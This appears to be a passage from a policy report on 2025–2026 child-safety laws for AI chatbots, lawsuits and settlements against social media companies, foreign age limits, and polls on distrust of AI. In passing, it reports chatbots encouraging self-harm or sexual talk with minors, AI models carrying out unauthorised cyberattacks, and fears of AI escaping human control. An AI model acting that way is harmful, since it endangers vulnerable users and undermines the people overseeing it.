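States had meanwhile begun to regulate chatbots. New York's first law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025, applies to users of all ages. It requires companies to have a way of responding to suicidal talk and to remind people regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

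California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a person's social needs, a definition that may be broad enough to include ChatGPT. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

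On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill backed by Common Sense Media. It would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things. Newsom said the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He had a point, since no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful sentence. A supporter could answer that without such a promise, a product isn't ready for children. The disagreement is about who has the burden of proof, as it was when Vivek Murthy said that nobody could call social media safe.

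Common Sense Media then prepared a ballot initiative to put the question to California's voters, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 they merged the two into a joint proposal that included age estimation, parental controls, independent safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. Both sides had reason to settle, because the deal spared Common Sense Media a campaign against a far richer opponent and let OpenAI help write the rules it would have to follow.

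Other companies also took part in the drafting. In September 2026, NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their most important products. A law whose definition covers only products marketed as companions would not apply to ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Raines' lawsuit.

New York's legislators voted unanimously in June 2026 to give final passage to S 9051, a bill that prohibits companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. The state's attorney general could seek up to $25,000 for each violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

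The closest federal equivalent is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsor. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

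Senator Blumenthal based his case on social media, which he said had taught senators not to rely on companies to regulate themselves. He told the committee, "I'm done with 'trust us,'" according to remarks his office published.

House members included chatbots in a broader internet bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. It would also require parental controls for chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI. The House passed the bill on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, using a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast. That was 11 votes more than it needed.

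Five weeks later, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package. It contained four bills, aimed at addictive design as well as chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

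| Measure | Main rules for minors | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Break reminders, crisis referrals, limits on sexual material | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | No companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Vetoed October 2025 |
| New York S 9051 | No companion chatbots under 18 | Passed by the legislature, June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | No companion chatbots under 18, with age checks and criminal penalties | Approved by a Senate committee, April 2026 |
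| KIDS Act | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI, parental controls | Passed by the House, June 2026 |
| Senate Commerce package | Family accounts, privacy safeguards | Approved in committee, August 2026 |

More senators introduced bills over the summer. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a national framework for child safety, privacy and parental control of chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A month later Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed to prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic conversations with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

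### Age checks, privacy and free speech

Most of the objections start from the fact that a company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued on the website Techdirt that the KIDS Act would push services into checking everybody's age, even though its KOSA section is not supposed to require this. If a company is liable for harm to users it "knows" are minors, it can't safely rely on the ages users give. Mullin told readers to expect demands for driver's licences and passports, and systems that guess a user's age from a face scan or online behaviour. After the House voted, his colleague McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, urged the Senate to reject the bill.

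The loss of privacy could be worse with chatbots than with most websites because of what people tell them. An adult asking about depression might first have to attach proof of identity to an account that would then hold the whole conversation. Users also can't count on these records staying with the company that collected them, since Character.AI's records went up for sale along with the company.

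Legislators have responded by narrowing the checks. The Judiciary Committee amended the GUARD Act so that its age checks apply only to companion chatbots, Roll Call reported. California's SB 243 applies its strictest duties only when a company knows a user is a minor. Both choices weaken the protection, and no version protects every child while keeping every adult anonymous. Under SB 243, a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get the adult version, and under the amended GUARD Act a child could still use a general-purpose chatbot without an age check.

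Carolyn Iodice of FIRE, the free-speech organisation, accepted that officials may pursue people who use a website or an app to cause harm, but said the First Amendment does not let them "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". This free-speech objection applies better to social media, where a rule about the feed affects what people can say to each other, than to chatbots, whose replies no person wrote. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case left open whether those replies are speech. Even if they are not, a ban for everyone under 18 treats a 17-year-old the same as an eight-year-old.

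Civil liberties groups called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The committee partly met this objection too, by amending the bill to apply to companies that act knowingly. An earlier draft had much the same problem as AB 1064, because it would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversation with a minor.

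Another criticism is that legislators are copying rules that already failed. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and argued that many of them take age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media law. She works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group with funding from technology companies, and she prefers parental controls, industry standards and rules aimed at documented harms. Her description fits New York's ban and the GUARD Act, but it fits SB 243 less well, because the duties to interrupt a suicidal conversation and to remind someone that a chatbot isn't human address problems that Instagram's feed didn't have.

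Some supporters of regulation think the bills are too weak. The Senate's version of KOSA has a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression, but the House left it out. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the House bill would shield social media companies just as they were having to defend themselves in court. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who sponsored it, called it "an important milestone — not a finish line".

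### What voters told pollsters

Most voters opposed the ban on state AI laws, but the size of the majority depended on how the question was worded. Common Sense Media, which was campaigning against the ban, had Echelon Insights survey 1,022 voters in May 2025. When Echelon asked about including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill, 59% were opposed. When Echelon added that such a law could roll back protections for children, 70% said Congress should not prohibit state regulation. And 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

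The 59% figure is the most trustworthy of the three because its question had the least leading wording. It is still a clear majority, and Republicans opposed the provision by 50% to 31% even though their own party had written it. Mentioning children might explain the rise to 70%, but the two questions differed in other ways, so the 11-point gap is only a rough indication of that effect.

Echelon also asked voters to choose between protecting children from dangers online and generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. They chose protecting children by 86% to 7%. The result reveals little about their views on preemption, because most supporters of preemption say they want to protect children too, and voters could choose that answer whether they wanted the states or the federal government to do it.

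In Echelon's poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. When Third Way asked voters in July 2026 who was best suited to regulate technology, 30% chose the federal government and 21% chose state and local governments, Whittaker reports. Three-quarters agreed that the country needs national standards. Supporters of preemption can cite that result, but agreeing to national standards doesn't mean giving up state laws, because national standards can set a minimum that states may exceed.

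Third Way's memo reports support for eliminating state laws that slow down innovation as 15% in one place, the lowest for any proposal in the poll, and as 37% in another, among the bottom three. Probably 15% of voters strongly supported the proposal and 37% supported it to some degree, since the memo reports strong and total support separately for the most popular proposals. If so, quoting the 15% as total support makes the idea look less than half as popular as it was.

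In the same poll, 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots used by children, and 84% supported them for the most powerful AI models. But more voters strongly supported the chatbot standards (70%) than the standards for powerful models (58%). That difference may be why politicians who want to regulate AI so often begin with child safety.

### The White House offers a trade

*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration offered to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification law if Congress blocked state AI laws. The NO FAKES Act would protect people from unauthorised AI copies of their voices and likenesses. The offer would have met the demands Blackburn had made a year earlier on behalf of children and artists. Cruz had tried to pass preemption in 2025 by exempting the states' child-safety laws,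 whereas the White House offered to support federal child-safety laws in exchange.

House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach. They published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the draft applied to laws related to AI development. That would seem to include a state rule on how companies test powerful models before release. A rule on what a chatbot may say to a 13-year-old is harder to call a law about development, so child-safety laws might have survived where broader ones did not. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

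The House passed the KIDS Act that month without the trade. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the bill left out the preemption of state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies had wanted. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the final text with Guthrie, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said that states could pass stronger laws, including a duty of care. A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general warned that it could still limit what states could enforce. Pallone's stated intention carries some weight, but companies could dispute his reading of the bill in court, and the attorneys general would have to defend it.

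In September, senators from both parties negotiated over a much broader bill. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

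### Does child safety lead to broader rules or replace them?

Voting for a chatbot bill might make a politician more willing to vote for a general AI law, but it might also make him feel that he has done enough. The White House's offer is the clearest attempt to replace broader AI laws with narrower ones, since states would have lost their laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk in exchange for federal laws on children, artists and age checks.

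The two states with the most prominent AI laws passed both child-safety laws and broader AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, two weeks before he signed SB 243. New York adopted a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, six months before its legislature voted to ban companion chatbots for minors. The broader law came first in California and between the two chatbot measures in New York, so child-safety legislation can't simply have led to the broader laws, but it didn't prevent them either.

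Newsom seems to have cared more about how strict a bill was than about its subject. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53, and in 2025 he vetoed AB 1064 while signing the milder SB 243. Both states have Democratic majorities and long experience with technology companies, so other states may not follow the same pattern.

In Congress, narrow bills have gone further than broad ones. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to take them down within 48 hours. Its lead sponsor was Cruz, who also fought harder than any other senator to stop states from regulating AI. The House has passed a child-safety bill that covers chatbots, and two Senate committees have approved others with no votes against. The broad proposals of June and September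 2026 were still drafts when their negotiators last published them.

A unanimous committee vote is a poor guide to what becomes law, though. The full Senate passed KOSA 91 to 3 in 2024, and two years later the bill was back in committee. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that senators would still have to settle their differences with the House. Everyone can vote to protect children while the details are open, but disputes over the duty of care and preemption start when the two chambers have to agree on one text.

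The duty of care is also the best evidence that child safety proposals can lead to broader rules. Senators had spent years arguing for it in KOSA, and in September it appeared in a draft that covered AI companies in general. The negotiators could have taken the idea from negligence law, where it is long established, but many of them had already voted for it in KOSA.

The pressure for a broad law in the autumn of 2026 had other sources. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill. In December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) cited, near the top, unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models and the fear that AI might escape human control.

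### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader for a plan on AI from their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI companies, clear rules to hold them accountable, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human control. He did not mention child safety, and he described young people as job seekers who can't find a first position.

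Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, and attention to the costs of data centres (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised investigations, with categories for chips, data centres and surveillance but none for children. These senators no longer introduce the case for regulating AI with child safety, though Democrats may not have lost interest in the subject, since the child-safety bills already exist and have sponsors.

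By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster. They will need Republican votes to pass those bills, and Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override his veto. In June, his administration made an end to state AI laws its condition for supporting federal child-safety laws.

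## Courts and governments act against social media, 2025–2026

While Congress negotiated over child safety, two American juries found against social media companies. On 24 March 2026 jurors in New Mexico found that Meta had misled young people about its platforms. On 25 March jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, partly to blame for a young woman's depression and anxiety. In August Meta settled with nearly every state. Campaigners who had complained in 2023 that nobody was holding social media companies to account could now cite verdicts, and lawyers could try the same arguments in cases about chatbots.

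### How a product-design claim works

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court sets out a common test. A company is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and another party supplied the information. If any condition is not met, the claim can go ahead.

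Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching dieting videos on Instagram. If her parents sue Meta for failing to remove the videos, they will probably lose, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. In a product-design claim, which would not rely on the videos, they would argue that Meta sent her notifications through the night and built an endless feed, and that a company must make its product reasonably safe no matter who wrote the posts.

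This argument worked against Snapchat in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). A federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect the company from a suit over a filter that displayed users' speed, combined with a reward system that encouraged dangerous behaviour. The suit did not depend on what anyone had posted. Endless scrolling is a harder case because a feed without content would not hook anyone. Meta and Google objected repeatedly during the Los Angeles trial that the questioning was straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

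### The two verdicts

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. According to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state chose to sue Meta over its own conduct rather than as a publisher. The jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, Newsday reported.

To set the penalty, the jurors had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they didn't know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. They found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. Prosecutors had asked for more than five times as much. Under their instructions, the jurors were deciding what Meta had told people, and they could reach the $375 million total without deciding that Instagram had made anyone ill. ABC News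 described the verdict more broadly, as a finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health.

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old whom the court identified as Kaley said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her existing mental health problems. The jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, though not necessarily the only or main cause. They awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, 70% of it from Meta. Because they also found malice, they added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Daily Journal reported that the jurors split 10 to 2 on questions about negligence, which is enough in a California civil trial. TikTok and Snap had settled with Kaley before the trial began.

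Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too. Meta's spokesperson said teenage mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That fairly describes the research, but it doesn't rebut the verdict, because the jurors could hold Meta liable while accepting that other things had also hurt Kaley. Meta may have a stronger argument under Section 230, because courts haven't settled where to draw the line between a feed and its contents.

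### What the New Mexico judge would and would not order

After the New Mexico verdict, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim more often upheld in cases about smoke or polluted water. On 6 August he agreed, because the harm had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other companies shared the blame.

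One expert told Biedscheid that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. The expert based this estimate on medical research and a 2023 student survey, adjusted for other influences the survey had recorded. The estimate is open to the same objections as the single surveys that Haidt and his critics argue about. Biedscheid's ruling doesn't settle the scientific dispute, because he needed less proof than a researcher would. The test under New Mexico law is whether a company's conduct was a significant link in the chain of causes, and he thought the way Meta designed its platforms made harm highly probable, even without the percentages.

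He wrote that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms help make the platforms compulsive for teenagers, but he did not order Meta to change them. These features govern how people see other users' posts, so he feared that changing them would violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. He also worried that rules for Meta alone would send its users to rivals that were not in court. He instead ordered Meta to stop most notifications to teenagers at night and during school, hide "like" counts by default, and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.

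The product-design claim has a serious weakness. It can get a case past Section 230 and in front of a jury, but a judge who accepts all of it may still feel unable to change the features plaintiffs complain about most. Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico as well, and the five-year period for its obligations pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

### Meta's settlement with the states

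In the largest case, twenty-nine states sued Meta together in 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, took it to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

News reports gave different numbers of parties to the settlement. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) lists 51 jurisdictions: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Texas made its own agreement, and including it gives 48 states and 52 attorneys general, which probably explains why those numbers also appear. Florida and New Mexico did not join.

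The 51 jurisdictions will receive up to $17.1 billion and Texas will receive more than $1 billion, so some headlines gave a total of $18 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the federal judge in Oakland approved the deal with 29 states after a hearing in which she pressed the lawyers on its details.

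The settlement is stricter than Biedscheid's order in several respects:

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with 51 jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, with compulsory pauses |
| Night | No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., with exceptions | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| School hours | No push notifications, with exceptions | No push notifications |
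| "Like" counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Recommendation algorithm | No change | Option of a feed that is not personalised |
| Duration | Five years | Five years for the daily limit, ten for most other terms |

If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube agree to comparable terms, the daily limit becomes one hour on each platform and lasts ten years. Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a specified level of accuracy. An independent auditor will check its compliance. The deal gives private individuals no new right to sue if Meta breaks its promises, but it leaves the existing claims of families and school districts in place, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas's terms are similar, with a two-hour limit, stricter age checks, a night mode and no notifications in school hours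 by default (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

The deal even disposed of the states' claims over Cambridge Analytica, the scandal that had helped turn opinion against Facebook eight years earlier.

### Social media's "Big Tobacco" moment?

Several newspapers compared the settlement with the one American states reached with cigarette companies in 1998. Georgia's attorney general called it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, said the settlement proved "that the prospect of paying real money works".

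The money looks smaller next to Meta's revenue, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put at $201 billion for 2025. News From The States reported that the states will receive their payments over a decade. The guaranteed part therefore averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's shares rose about 1.5% on the morning of the deal.

Lawyers who want stricter rules were divided about the rest of the settlement. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, a discussion led by Hendrix (2026), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute pointed out that tobacco "wasn't actually a moment, it was a movement", which took four decades of lawsuits. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which sues technology companies, thought the new restrictions were significant but said they left the personalised feed, the core of Meta's business, largely unchanged. Matthew Lawrence, a law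 professor at Emory University, called the settlement a Trojan horse because he feared it would steer the country towards letting the industry regulate itself, with no duty of care and with rules that could keep out new platforms built on a different model.

Lawrence is right that the deal suits Meta in some ways. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", and the company would prefer its rivals to lose teenage users at the same rate. But "modest" seems the wrong word for the time limit. A 14-year-old who now spends five hours a day on Instagram would lose three of them, and in the research the risk of depression stands out among the heaviest users. The limit could still fail if the age checks are poor, or if she spends those three hours on TikTok.

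The tobacco comparison is weakest on the science. By the 1990s, researchers had known for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas social media companies can still contest causation. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, who thinks the companies have decent defences because a plaintiff would struggle to show that a particular feature injured her. He thinks they settle even cases they might win because jurors dislike them and a verdict could be enormous.

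The social media companies have settled many of the cases. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. In the weeks before and after a second Los Angeles trial opened, TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with the two teenage plaintiffs, with Snap settling last, on 2 November. Such trials are "bellwethers", test cases meant to show both sides what the remaining cases are worth. There are more than 3,000 other cases in the California courts and over 3,000 in the federal courts. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University complained to Bansal that a bellwether that settles doesn't show whether plaintiffs are likely to win or how much, which is its purpose. Kaley's is the only personal injury case from the Los Angeles group in which jurors have decided whether social media harmed somebody.

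### How far the legal theory reaches chatbots

A lawyer who sues a chatbot company has less need to separate design from content, because the company's own system generates the replies. Biedscheid, for example, declined to order changes to Instagram's feed, but he ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. He mentioned neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment in the part of the order about chatbots.

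He reasoned from what a company ought to foresee. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, he wrote, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. The same reasoning would apply to OpenAI, which argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. For now, though, the order binds only Meta, and only in one state. The multistate settlement may do less about chatbots, since none of the changes that Georgia's attorney general listed concerns them.

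The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle to lawsuits over chatbots than to lawsuits over social media feeds. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let a mother sue after TikTok's algorithm showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a choking "challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The court held that the algorithm's choices were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't cover them. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression. If ChatGPT's replies are OpenAI's words, OpenAI may lose its Section 230 defence but gain a First Amendment one. Judge Conway rejected the free-speech defence in the Garcia case only provisionally, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal. Claims about features such as a chatbot's memory, or its failure to end a conversation about suicide, may be safer for plaintiffs than claims about particular sentences.

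Deception claims should carry over most easily to chatbots. New Mexico's jurors only had to decide what Meta had told the public and what young people would have done had they known more. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of deception. A public nuisance claim would be much harder. Biedscheid heard from school officials who dealt with Instagram's effects every day and from experts with years of state surveys, and nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots yet.

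Steyer said in Axios' *Big Tech faces Big Resistance* that "Meta's settlement is a warning for the AI industry". He campaigns for stricter AI rules, so he has a reason to say this. But a chatbot company's lawyers would probably give the same warning, because jurors in two states have now shown they will punish a technology company for how it treated young people.

### Australia sets a minimum age of 16

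Biedscheid rejected the state's stricter age checks and adopted Meta's milder proposal, which includes asking for proof of age when Meta's systems predict that a user is under 13. He did so partly because American privacy law restricts what information companies may collect from children under 13. He thought legislatures and regulators should find a reliable way to check younger children's ages, and noted that Australia, Britain and the European Union had all made their rules through parliaments rather than lawsuits.

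Australia went furthest. Its Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024, which took effect on 10 December 2025, requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that don't can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent to an exception, but neither they nor their children face penalties. The first platforms covered were Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch. In a YouGov poll in November 2024, 77% of Australians supported the limit, up from 61% that August.

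In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Supporters took this as proof that companies could find young users when the law required it. But the figure is more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 16, so it must include many second or abandoned accounts, and it doesn't show how many children stopped using social media. Critics pointed to teenagers who had fooled the face scans or moved to apps the ban didn't cover. The law also bans only accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, and without the parental controls that come with a supervised account. None of this early evidence was about sleep, friendships or depression, which were the reasons for the law.

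Other governments went ahead without waiting for it. Denmark's main parties agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15 for social media, with parents able to consent from 13, and Malaysia announced a minimum of 16. In January 2026 the French National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15. A week later, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed 16. As with AI, these governments acted before the evidence was complete, though Orben's advice would also require them to measure the results and change their policies if necessary.

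Most of these limits do not cover chatbots. Australia's applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with each other. This leaves out ChatGPT and any companion that talks to one person at a time, so a 14-year-old who loses her Instagram account can still use a chatbot. Australia's online safety regulator dealt with chatbots separately, through industry codes that took effect in March 2026 and require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from minors. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media and video platforms, with access from 13 if parents consent.

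### Britain considers chatbots and social media together

Britain already had the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to protect children from harmful material but sets no general minimum age for social media. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted by 261 to 150 to ban under-16s from social media. The government preferred to consult first, and in March it opened a consultation on a minimum age, night-time curfews, limits on features such as infinite scrolling, and restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots.

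The existing Act covered chatbots only in part, because it was written for services on which users share material or search the web. A chatbot that only talks to one person could fall outside it. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close this gap by making all chatbot companies comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties are narrower than an age limit. They would apply to a chatbot that produces sexual images of children, but would not prevent lonely teenagers from talking to chatbots for hours.

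British researchers are also running the kind of study that Australia lacked when it legislated. Amy Orben, the psychologist who described the cycle of technology panics, is co-leading a randomised trial planned for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford. An app limits some of them to an hour of social media a day and blocks it overnight. The researchers assign whole year groups, so that friends cut down together and nobody is left out. Earlier trials asked isolated volunteers to give up an app, so they could not test the effect of friends cutting down together. The trial does not restrict chatbots, so it will not show whether a similar limit on those would help.

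## How far distrust of social media explains distrust of AI, 2026

The lawsuits and age limits were mostly about children, but American adults also have their own reasons to distrust AI, as workers, customers and voters. The comparison with social media suggests that they expect AI to turn out the way social media did. If so, people who distrust social media should tend to distrust AI, and the groups that dislike social media most should also dislike AI most.

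### How many Americans are hostile to AI

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and reported the results in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected equally positive and negative effects. Even so, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently.

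Other pollsters asked different questions and also found more critics than supporters. Smith's *Poll* (2026) reported that of the topics in NBC News' March survey, only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular than AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October Ipsos survey in which 57% called AI bad for society.

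| Survey in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February | 5,119 adults | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% |
| NBC News, March | Registered voters | Feelings about AI | 46% | 26% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 adults | Harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 adults | Harm or good overall | 39% | 9% |
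| Pew, June | 3,488 adults | Concern or excitement | 52% | 9% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The positive share varies so much mainly because only some pollsters offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in Pew's June survey. Nearly everyone in the Ipsos survey gave either a positive or a negative answer, and many people with mixed feelings apparently chose "good".

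Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found more negative than positive views of AI in all five surveys he examined. The surveys came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. He was looking for what Americans think away from the arguments online, so he accepted only probability samples, for which critics can't volunteer. Protests and angry posts are a less reliable guide because they come from people who feel strongly, and a vocal minority could make the backlash look bigger than it is.

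The suspicion about a vocal minority is closer to the truth for strength of feeling. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, so most of its critics held milder views. Only 2% called it "extremely good". Few voters consider AI a top issue, either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 6% of 3,008 registered voters named it as one of their two most important issues.

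It is also unclear how much the share of people hostile to AI has grown. Pew found that 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% again in June 2026, according to McClain and Park. But Quinnipiac and Gallup found that opinion had become more negative over the past year. These results are compatible, because someone who already felt uneasy in 2023 may have decided only recently that AI will do more harm than good.

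### AI and social media in the same survey

The most direct comparison is in YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked 2,177 adult citizens in February and March to rate the effects of six technologies on society. Majorities were positive about computers (77%), the internet (65%), smartphones (61%) and television (56%). Only AI and social media had more negative ratings than positive ones, by 43% to 29% for AI and 53% to 26% for social media.

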